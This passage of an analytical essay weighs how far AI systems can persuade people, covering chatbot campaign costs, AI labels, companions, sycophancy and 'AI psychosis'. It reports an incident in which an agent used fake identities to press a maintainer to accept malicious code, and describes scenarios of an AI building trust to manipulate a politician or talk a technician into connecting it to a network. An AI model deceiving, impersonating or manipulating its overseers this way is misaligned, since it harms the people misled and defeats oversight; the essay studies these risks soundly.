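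Chen and colleagues then compared the cost of winning a vote by chatbot with the cost of winning one by ordinary video advertising.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
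| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Chatbots come out cheaper in this calculation only because of the effects it assumes. In the experiments, a human's video persuaded people about as well as the chatbot did. To estimate how much of that effect would remain outside a survey, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners about unskippable YouTube advertisements. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The calculation applies the lowest answer, 1%, to the video but counts the chatbot's effect in full.

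With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, it would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Nobody knows the right figure for chatbots. Some loss seems likely, because Chen and colleagues found that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey participants did. But people who choose to start a conversation may well be more attentive than people waiting for a video to begin.

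The number of people who respond limits persuasion more than money does. The survey website had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and chatting with all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would cost about $4 million at the prices in the test, which a national campaign could easily afford, but it would yield an estimated 57,000 votes, or fewer than one for every 2,000 adults.

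Since then, chatbots have probably become better at persuading the people who talk to them. The chatbots in these experiments typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, far less than the AI that beat the champion debaters, and they only matched the human videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven recent models on two issues and found that they shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements. This result raises the estimated rate of persuasion among people who talk to these models, but it doesn't show how many people would start talking to them.

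### People who are already listening

The attention problem is much smaller for a system that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six well-known chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives an example from Jacob Teeny, who studies the psychology of persuasion at Northwestern University. Someone asks a chatbot about dinner, and it mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The user had no chance to decline a political conversation.

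A remark like that would have a tiny effect compared with a full conversation. Suppose it had one hundredth of the lasting effect in the example, or 0.05 percentage points. An assistant that made the remark to a million users would still gain 500 votes, more than twice as many as the campaign that had to advertise. Access to an audience can therefore make up for a very large loss of persuasive power per person. But the assistant would run a different risk, because some users would notice the pattern and complain publicly.

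The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it remains unclear to what extent people would voluntarily have the long conversations that were most persuasive in its own large study. People do spend hours with chatbots on their own work and problems, but that doesn't mean they would choose to read 40 claims about immigration.

The chain is also very different for a single target. Our technician sits beside the chat window for eight hours, and reading its messages may be part of her job, so reach and attention are close to 100%. The effect has to last only until she plugs in the cable. Three of the five steps that protect a population from mass persuasion therefore give her almost no protection. She is left with her judgement of the source and of what it tells her.

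### Does it help to know that the speaker is a machine?

The first experiment by Chen and colleagues tested whether people discount what a chatbot tells them when they know it is a machine. Some of the chatbots introduced themselves as human and others as AI, and both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The estimated difference in their persuasive effect was zero. Given the margin of error, admitting to being an AI could have reduced the chatbot's immediate effect by at most about a fifth.

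One weakness of that result is that participants may not have believed the chatbots that claimed to be human. The University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study there in which 33 people pretended to be considering a decision such as going vegan or buying an electric car. Each chatted with either a human persuader or GPT-4, which was told not to reveal that it was a computer. Almost all participants worked out when they were talking to an AI, yet they found it more persuasive than the humans. If people in the larger experiment identified the AI just as easily, both groups knew they were talking to a machine, and the lack of difference between them would be weak evidence that it doesn't matter who seems to be speaking.

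Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, dealt with this problem by checking what participants believed. People read messages about public policies with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. Among those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the messages were, or on whether they intended to share them.

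People are sometimes more receptive to an argument when they think an AI wrote it. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who gave people an argument against a view they held. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but some thought a human had written it and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to the argument, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile towards the other side. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. These experiments measured openness, which may not lead people to change their minds.

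Earlier studies, however, had mixed results, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. Some found that people rated sources labelled as AI less competent or found their arguments less persuasive, while others found little such effect. The label's effect probably depends on the topic and on what people think of AI at the time. An average effect of zero could also result from the label making some readers more trusting and others less.

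Still, these results weaken the idea that an AI is much less persuasive when people know it is an AI. Many people seem to think an AI is competent and has no motive to mislead them, rather than treating the label "AI" as a warning about the source. A listener who suspects an agenda when a political opponent makes an argument may not suspect one when a machine makes it, even if whoever runs the machine has the same agenda.

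Most labels in these experiments identified what wrote the message but not what the sender wanted. The technician has a reason for distrust that the participants lacked, because her employer has deliberately kept this AI off the network. An experiment that labelled a message as the work of an AI trying to get the reader to break a rule would test her case much better. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that people may see an AI as more neutral in a scientific study than they would elsewhere. The experiments therefore show that merely knowing a message came from a machine protects people very little, but not that people would ignore a known conflict of interest.

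People may also stop being able to recognise machines. GPT-4 was already an old model when the British Columbia study appeared, and Vered Shwartz, the computer scientist who described the results, thought it would soon be impossible to tell AI from a person. This may hardly matter for an argument about tuition fees, because readers react to it in much the same way whoever wrote it. But it matters a great deal when a message's effect depends on who sent it, as with a supervisor's permission to connect the cable.

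### Borrowing someone else's trust

An AI that people don't trust can pretend to be someone they do trust. The receiver is still suspicious of AI, but she doesn't apply that suspicion to a message she thinks came from someone else. Impersonation can also help at the earlier steps, since people are more likely to open a message from their manager than one from a stranger. The reminders to vote suggest that a familiar sender can greatly increase a message's effect.

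The earlier formula for belief gives a rough idea of how much an impersonator can gain from the trust placed in someone else. Suppose the technician trusts her supervisor 99.9% and at first thinks there is a 1% chance that the cooling has failed. She then gets an email in her supervisor's name reporting the failure. Her belief rises to about 83% if she thinks one such email in a thousand is fake, but only to about 17% if she thinks one in twenty is.

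An impersonator can therefore exploit only the trust people still have in the channel, and that trust falls as people learn about forgeries. Real supervisors lose trust too. Once the technician expects one email in twenty to be fake, even a true warning from her supervisor leaves her only 17% sure. Impersonation works best early on, or against people who haven't heard about it, though it could work well again later if identity checks made forgeries rare.

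A sender with several false identities can also make them agree with each other, so that one source looks like several independent witnesses. A human fraudster can do this too, but he has to write each identity's messages himself and keep the stories consistent, while software can easily run many identities at once.

### The maintainer who refused the code

In July 2026, an AI agent tried this on real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

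In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers who usually decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

According to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, the first person to raise the alarm was a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas looking for projects to contribute to. After he posted a public warning, the account that had submitted the code insisted that it was harmless. A second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed and urged the maintainer to accept it. The student told Reuters that their detailed explanations made him "second-guess" whether he was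 accusing someone wrongly. He asked another AI system to check the code, and it supported his suspicion. The project's creator then rejected the change for security reasons.

The student thought the agent was human because it was clearly lying to him, and he didn't think an AI could lie to real developers. This mistaken belief helped hide that the agent was an AI, but it didn't make the lie more convincing. The code had made him suspicious, so he recognized the danger even though he thought a human was behind it.

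This case shows that an existing AI system can choose impersonation and invented agreement to reach a goal, without instructions to deceive anyone. A sceptic could reasonably have called this speculation before it happened. The case can't show how often AI systems would do this in ordinary use. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, including some runs in which a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. AISI also couldn't be certain how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people rather than a fictional test.

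The case is even weaker evidence of how likely such an approach is to succeed. Even if the same deception worked on nine maintainers out of ten, one attempt in ten would still end in a refusal. Successes within the test probably did not go unnoticed, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found no real-world harm. But it also judged that several cases came close to succeeding and failed only because people were alert.

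The project's working methods also helped its defenders. Anyone could read the proposed change, so a reviewer could judge the code without deciding whom to believe. The argument took place in public, where someone with no role in the project could object. The false identities also seem to have been strangers to the maintainer, who therefore had little reason to trust them. A private message to the technician in the name of a supervisor she has known for years would face none of these obstacles.

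## Can an AI earn enough trust to raise the limit?

Impersonation fails if the technician telephones her supervisor to check. An AI that people trust under its own name doesn't run that risk. After a year of good advice, it could make one harmful request in the same tone and format as hundreds of helpful ones, and people screening for anything odd would find nothing. This is the most serious reply to the case for a low audience limit, because it applies even if people ignore weird messages and distrust strangers. They would already know the AI and rely on it every day.

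### The politician's best adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which an AI wants a busy politician to believe that his longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. The AI first gives him a series of surprising warnings that turn out to be true. It then raises concerns about an infrastructure bill, but he overrules it. His state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and his approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping him limit the damage, and he concludes that he should listen when it pushes back.

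By now the AI also controls much of what he reads. Over the next month, he sees more and more evidence against the adviser. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to an AI. A think tank report, fabricated by an AI, has graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have consistently failed. Emails from constituents, some real and some fake, demand action on the issue the adviser told him to ignore. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments it can find. He treats all this as coming from half a dozen independent sources, although it all leads back to the same AI.

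The politician then has to decide whether to keep the AI as an adviser. He may remember times when it was wrong, but it is his most capable adviser, and he has learned to rely on it for hard decisions. According to the essay, most cases will probably be less dramatic. In those cases, the politician has no more reason to doubt the AI's claim than its earlier surprising claims that proved true, so he never investigates it.

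The AI needs little eloquence for any of this. The author claims only that it could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dropping a trusted colleague, but could not make anyone believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

The politician's main error is to treat evidence of competence as evidence of goodwill, since a dishonest AI could have given the same warning about the bill. But it isn't practical for him to check every recommendation. If the AI makes 1,000 a year and each takes two hours to check properly, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year. If he checks 50 at random and only one of the 1,000 is a lie, he has a 95% chance of missing it. He could save his checks for decisions he can't undo, but the AI could split such a decision into steps that each look reversible.

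People sometimes believe even a strange claim when it comes from a source they trust. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a television hoax from the last year of the Soviet Union, in which the musician Sergey Kuryokhin argued that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he turned into one. Kuryokhin interviewed real authorities about side issues and edited the footage to look like a growing consensus. Viewers were used to dignified state television that might broadcast lies, but never ones like this, and by one estimate 11.3 million of them believed the programme. However, they risked nothing by believing it and didn't have to act on it.

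### Would a human expert be any different?

The essay's author answers three objections. One is that governments adopt technology too slowly for an AI to get near the people it wants to influence. The author replies that adoption is already well under way. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's model Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. A commenter on the essay added a British case in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because an AI had made up an earlier visit by their team to Britain. The local police chief resigned. Nobody was trying to deceive the police, so the case shows only that officials sometimes use an AI's claims without checking them.

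Another objection is that people stubbornly resist beliefs that go against their interests. The author answers that the politician gains by trusting an adviser that is nearly always right, even if accepting a particular claim hurts him. This explains why he would listen in general, but it is less convincing for a claim that threatens his career or identity. The author seems to accept this, since the AI in the scenario does best when it fits new claims into what the politician already believes.

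The third objection is that people harmed by the lie will speak up and expose it. The author points out that the AI decides what reaches the politician, and may leave out a rebuttal or summarise it unfairly. If the sacked adviser walks into the office to protest, he has one argument against many. The author's historical example, tobacco executives who maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, is weaker because they had money at stake and may not have believed it themselves.

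The most substantial criticism came from a commenter who compared the AI to a human technical adviser. Such advisers often have their own agendas. They may exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This causes problems, but it has not destroyed any democracy. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems about as large, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to the AI advisers on almost everything. The commenter also expected developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned.

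The author said human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision makers, who still did nearly all the important thinking themselves. An AI that acts as executive assistant, expert and summariser of documents would change both conditions. When asked what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that a human adviser couldn't, the author had no particular guess, but suggested that many individually harmless decisions might together be catastrophic.

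The comparison with human experts seems fair for today's assistants, which work alongside rival experts, civil servants and journalists. It weakens as more officials use the same system, because human advisers have different biases that partly cancel out, whereas copies of one model would tend to push everyone in the same direction. The commenter eventually agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a much more capable AI on every question of strategy, but thought it odd to call this persuasion when it depends on the AI's competence. The word fits if persuasion means changing what people do through communication, though the politician's adviser would lose his job whatever we call it.

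### Persuasion takes time

Beth Barnes wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* when GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was still new. She argues that persuaders are limited most by how little time they have with each person. A canvasser gets ten minutes on a doorstep, while a partner or close friend gets years. An AI with ordinary skill could change people's views a great deal if they spent enough time with it as a companion, assistant, tutor or therapist. Someone who talks to an assistant for half an hour a day over two years spends 365 hours with it, the equivalent of about 2,200 ten-minute doorstep conversations.

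Barnes describes three systems that would count as persuasive.

| System | What it achieves with half the people who try it | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know it may lie and fake videos, but after talking to it they trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
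| Assistant | It is so reliable on things they can check that they ask it about things they can't, and they let it filter their news | 30% |

Each probability is her estimate of the chance that the system would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She called them "very made-up numbers". Only the first system needs exceptional skill. The assistant closely resembles the politician's AI, and many people already use chatbots in roughly this way.

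She also notes that an AI doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently. It only has to make sure that the person comes back before the effect wears off. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each day's use shifts an opinion by s points, and a fraction d of any shift survives until the next day. The total then approaches

s + sd + sd² + … = s / (1 − d).

The chatbot in the referendum example kept 38% of its effect after five weeks. If the effect fades by the same proportion each day, about 97.3% of it remains from one day to the next. At that rate, a daily nudge of 0.2 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect, would produce a total shift that levels off at about 7 points, most of it within three months. This assumes that daily nudges add up and that nothing pushes opinion the other way, and nobody has tested either assumption.

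Barnes herself notes, as a reason for doubt, that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Nearly all Americans spent those six years in contact with friends, relatives and the news, so long exposure alone doesn't change most people's politics. But perhaps their friends mostly agreed with them already, in which case an AI with its own aim would be a new kind of influence.

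### Do people act on an AI's advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it.

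That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the AI's advice, after a chat about hobbies. Some of the advice was probably easy to take or matched what people already meant to do. Even so, more than 60% of people reported following advice that an automated rater classed as high-stakes. The advice was also mostly good. The researchers blocked harmful messages before participants saw them, and these made up only 0.09% of the model's messages. The trial therefore shows that people act on sensible advice from an AI, but not whether they would act on bad advice.

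It also involved only one conversation, so it couldn't show whether trust grows. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Their feeling of closeness to it rose by about 0.15 points a day, on a scale where the average was 4.2. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose almost as fast, and their willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 points a day. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

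These changes are small, but they happened within a week. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't rule out that people simply answered the same questions more generously each day. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations didn't make people feel closer to it or more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a final task. It may have made them slightly more willing to accept plausible suggestions, which are the dangerous ones in the politician's case, but that result came from an exploratory analysis and could easily be chance.

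### Does a good record matter?

The best direct test contradicts the scenario's assumption that people trust an adviser more after it has been right many times. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 490 people about small moral dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300.

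Participants first tried out a system called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half absurd ones, such as telling a person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the sensible version about 71 points higher on a 100-point scale. Then everyone read the same kind of well-written advice about their dilemma, supposedly from AdviceAI. This advice changed their answers by about the same amount whether the system had been sensible or absurd a few minutes earlier. One reasonable answer also raised the absurd version's average rating from −33 to about zero on a scale from −50 to 50.

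Another experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for recommending the more selfish option in a dilemma. A bare recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma moved people about seven points towards that option, and advice with good reasons was no more persuasive. Advice with ridiculous reasons, including laptops that become sentient and squirrels that tell fortunes, moved people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with an AI as long as the particular advice seems good enough.

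People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to whether its advice sways them. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

The laptop experiments give mixed evidence for the audience limit. They support the screening premise, because absurd reasons backfired. They count against the politician's story, in which persuasion depends mostly on a good record. But they also suggest that an AI may not need a record at all on minor questions, since people accept ordinary-looking advice from a system that has just produced nonsense.

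The result may not apply to decisions that matter. Nobody in these experiments lost anything by being wrong, and a system's advice about teamwork gives people little reason to trust or distrust its advice about whether to keep a promise to an uncle. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, where mistakes cost money, Claude's record did affect its influence. A politician whose state has just lost $40 million is more like the quiz takers, and would probably give the AI's record a lot of weight.

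### Companions and attachment

People can also come to trust an AI because they are fond of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some had preferred its style, but others described losing a friend. In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The protest shows that users will press a company to keep a model they like. But GPT-4o was not using its appeal to pursue a goal, so the episode can't show how far it could have steered them.

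Long-term evidence on AI companions is thin. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using the characters for companionship tended to have less human contact and, through that, lower well-being. The study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so some may have turned to the characters because they were already losing touch with people. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, so for many people the bond isn't very strong.

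Less human contact would make people easier to persuade, because friends are the most likely to tell them that an idea is crazy. In the DeepMind trial, two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice after five days with the chatbot. The third group, whose chatbot already had their answers to a long questionnaire, showed no such drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems less like a person, and so less like a replacement for one, when it is plainly using stored information about its user.

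### Delusions during long conversations

Journalists call the most extreme cases of chatbot influence "AI psychosis". In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality and often has delusions, which are false beliefs that survive strong evidence against them. Some people have developed delusions, or become much more certain of them, during weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot. Whether these cases are evidence that an AI can talk people into anything depends on how common they are and what the chatbot contributed.

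The best figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched its medical records from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI and identified 28 cases of AI psychosis. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people had received mental health care there, so the cases made up 0.013% of those patients. A Russian newspaper report, Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), breaks down the cases by the role the chatbot played.

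| Role | What the chatbot did | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Reinforced ideas that were already distorted | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Helped to build a harmful story | 1 |

The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had written about AI. Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania* describes a Danish search of about 54,000 psychiatric patients' records that used a wider definition of harm, which included suicidal thoughts and self-harm. That search found 38 patients, or about 0.07%. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated 0.07%, but for the share of weekly users whose messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be more than half a million people. Many of them would have been ill without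 ChatGPT, since any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis.

Prior vulnerability explains much of what happened at Vanderbilt. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot strengthened ideas that were already distorted. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients with psychosis who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused those episodes, because someone in the early stages of psychosis may stay up all night talking to a chatbot as a result of becoming ill. Even for the three "catalyst" cases, the researchers had only clinicians' notes, which can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

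The chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, known as sycophancy, seems to explain much of the rest. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. GPT-4o was especially prone to this, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a period covering little more than half of the months searched. That is more than chance would suggest, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had started to ask about them.

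A chatbot can also weaken the influence of people who might correct a delusion. *AI psihoza zavladala svetom*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, describes a June 2026 case report about a man in a manic episode whose chatbot confirmed his delusions and argued against his doctors' advice. His psychosis came from drugs or another substance, and the doctors who published the case stress that nobody can prove the chatbot caused it.

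A sycophantic chatbot goes along with its user's ideas, which is quite different from persuading people towards a set goal, as the politician's AI does. Barnes makes the related point that brain damage and drugs can produce absolute certainty in absurd beliefs, but it seems much harder to produce certainty in a particular belief that someone else has chosen. She adds, however, that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to manipulate in this way, which might be part of what happens in cults.

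The cases show that conversation with a machine can help keep some people's beliefs far from reality, against the advice of doctors, but not that an AI could make a healthy technician believe anything. A sender with a goal could still look for people whose ideas already suit that goal and simply agree with them.

### A limit that moves

The search premise, that greater intelligence doesn't make more messages acceptable, is roughly right for a single chat with a stranger but wrong for a year with an adviser. A more capable AI gives better advice, which earns it more trust, and people then accept messages they would have rejected from a stranger. The arithmetic of the ten correct statements shows how quickly trust could grow in a listener who expects dishonest senders to make mistakes. A 14-minute experiment with an unfamiliar chatbot therefore can't establish the limit for an assistant that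 someone has used every day for years.

Trust probably won't keep growing with intelligence, though. The politician can reward good advice only when he can tell that it was good. If the AI correctly predicts that a bridge will fail, he is impressed, but he can't tell whether its reasoning was slightly better than an engineer's or a thousand times better. Beyond a certain level, more intelligence doesn't earn the AI more trust. An AI might also win trust more easily by being pleasant than by being right, and being pleasant doesn't take great intelligence.

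Waiting has drawbacks for the AI too. While it builds trust, it has to do useful work for people whose aims it doesn't share, and it might be caught or replaced before it uses that trust. Companies now replace their models every few months. Some trust would pass to the successor, because people trust the product's name, but the protests over GPT-4o suggest that some is specific to one model. Trust also doesn't override every rule. The technician might believe the AI about a failing disk and still refuse to touch the network cable, because her instructions forbid it whatever the AI tells her.

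We don't know how well these brakes would hold, because none of these studies tested repeated advice on serious matters from a system with a long record, which is the case that matters most. The five-day trial had no serious stakes, the 20-minute trial had only one conversation, and the year-long survey didn't measure whether anyone followed advice. A better experiment would give people an assistant for several months on work where mistakes cost them real money, such as forecasting or investment. The researchers would vary the length of the assistant's good record, then have it make one confident but wrong recommendation and count how many people followed it. They could also vary whether the evidence against the recommendation came through the assistant or from another source.

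Ethics committees would rightly object to such a test on medical decisions or people's savings, so some of the evidence will have to come from records of ordinary use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories, which should help show whether delusions began before or after the long conversations. Organisations that use AI advisers could similarly record how often staff overrule the system, and whether they do so less over time in cases where it later proves wrong.

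## Could persuasion go far beyond the best human persuaders?

The politician's AI needed patience and a good record, but hardly any eloquence. Many writers on superintelligence also expect it to be far better at persuasion itself than any human. A well-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. An AI with that skill could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it and influence what governments do. Bostrom mainly considers what an AI could do with the skill, and leaves open how far it could exceed the human level.

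In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion well before" AI became superhuman at general intelligence. He was right in at least a narrow sense, because AI systems now beat champion debaters in typed conversation, mostly by writing more. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen about a different worry, that one model talking to the whole world might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. This would depend more on the size of the audience than on the model's skill. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

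### Is the best human close to the maximum?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could be much better at founding cults than the most successful cult leaders in history. An AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but probably not a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people who normally dislike cults. Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies on anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value seen so far. For example, Socrates might have supposed that nothing could get colder than about 40°F, because Athens rarely did. Scientists later found the real minimum, but they had careful experiments and a theory that explained it.

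Nobody has a theory that puts the limit of persuasion at the human best, so Alexander is right that we shouldn't assume it lies there. But his comparison doesn't show how far beyond the best human persuaders the limit is. The most extreme case people know may be far from a limit or close to it. A cold day in Athens is nearly 280°C above absolute zero, while the human eye can respond to a handful of photons in the dark, so an eye could hardly be much more sensitive.

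Sceptics think persuasion is more like the eye, because evolution has worked on it for so long. This is a fair reason to expect a smaller gap in persuasion than in mathematics, but evolution was improving listeners at the same time. If speakers and listeners both improved, people could remain hard to persuade even though speakers were still far from the best possible. Language models also don't have to repeat this evolution, because they learn from enormous amounts of text written by the persuaders it produced.

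### Charismatic leaders

Alexander also thought that Hubbard was a poor upper limit, because we stop calling people cult leaders once they become successful enough. He ranked Hitler above Hubbard. Hitler joined a party with 55 members in 1919 and ruled Germany by 1933, and there are stories of people who hated him, went to a speech out of curiosity and came away devoted. He ranked Muhammad higher still, as a merchant who began by converting his family and friends and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander added that he wasn't calling Muhammad evil or manipulative, only a genius at creating movements.

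Hitler's speeches seem to have won few votes, though the stories about his power to persuade are mostly about them. His party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. He led it throughout, so his gift for speaking doesn't easily explain the rise, and mass unemployment arrived between the first and last of these elections. In a 2018 paper, the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert studied how his speeches affected the vote in five national elections. They found a negligible effect in all but the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. Their method can't measure how he won over party colleagues in private, or how far newspapers spread his message to towns he never visited.

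Alexander argued that racism and discontent have existed everywhere, yet there has been only one Hitler. Luck would explain that just as well as exceptional talent. If 1,000 agitators each have one chance in 1,000 of taking over a country, on average one of them will succeed, even if he is no more persuasive than the rest.

*slightly super persuasion will do* responds that dictators have more in common than luck. Most were unusually open about wanting power, and Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, so the essay infers that it helped them. It probably did, but it may only have led them to seek power, without making them more likely to succeed once they tried. To find out how much skill matters, we would have to compare successful dictators with equally ambitious people who failed, most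 of whom have been forgotten.

These leaders therefore show how much an audience will accept in a crisis, which is much more than the same audience would accept in ordinary times. Their success is weaker evidence of a general talent for persuasion that an AI could have more of.

### Combining many persuaders

Another argument for a large gap is that different persuaders succeed with different people. Few people would follow any particular cult leader or buy from any particular salesman, but perhaps most would give in to someone. If so, an AI that could imitate all the great persuaders and choose the right one for each listener would be far more persuasive than any of them.

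The size of this gain depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose 20 exceptional persuaders can each win over 5% of a population. If they all succeed with the same 5%, combining their abilities adds nothing. If each succeeds with a different 5%, together they could win over everyone. If their successes are independent, together they could win over 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The evidence suggests a good deal of overlap. In the conspiracy experiments, the people whose beliefs shifted most when the AI argued for a theory also tended to shift most when it argued against one. Some people seem to be easier to persuade, whatever the message. This overlap would put the combined figure well below 64%, though probably still above 5%.

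Some persuaders also owe their success to things that are hard to copy. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, and several of them left it. His arguments probably mattered less than who was making them. Charles Manson controlled his followers partly with drugs. An AI could repeat what these men said, even with a voice and a face, but it couldn't be a Black man who kept visiting Klan members as a friend.

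### Rehearsing on a simulated person

An AI might make up for this by knowing its listener better than any human could. If it had a good enough model of the technician, it could try thousands of openings on the model, look several replies ahead as a chess program does, and send her only the best one. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* similarly argued that accurate simulation would turn persuasion into an ordinary optimisation problem.

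A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "accurate". Suppose that the messages an AI could draft differ in their true effect on the technician, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the opinion scale. The AI drafts n messages, lets the simulated technician score them and sends the one with the highest score. If the scores have a correlation of r with the true effects, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain over an average message is

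gain = r × 2 × E(n),

where E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random drafts beats the average.

| Drafts tested | Gain with a perfect simulation (r = 1) | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with r = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 points | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |

Testing a million drafts on the worst simulation of the listener gains less than testing ten on a perfect one. More computing power therefore helps a persuader only to the extent that its model of the listener is accurate.

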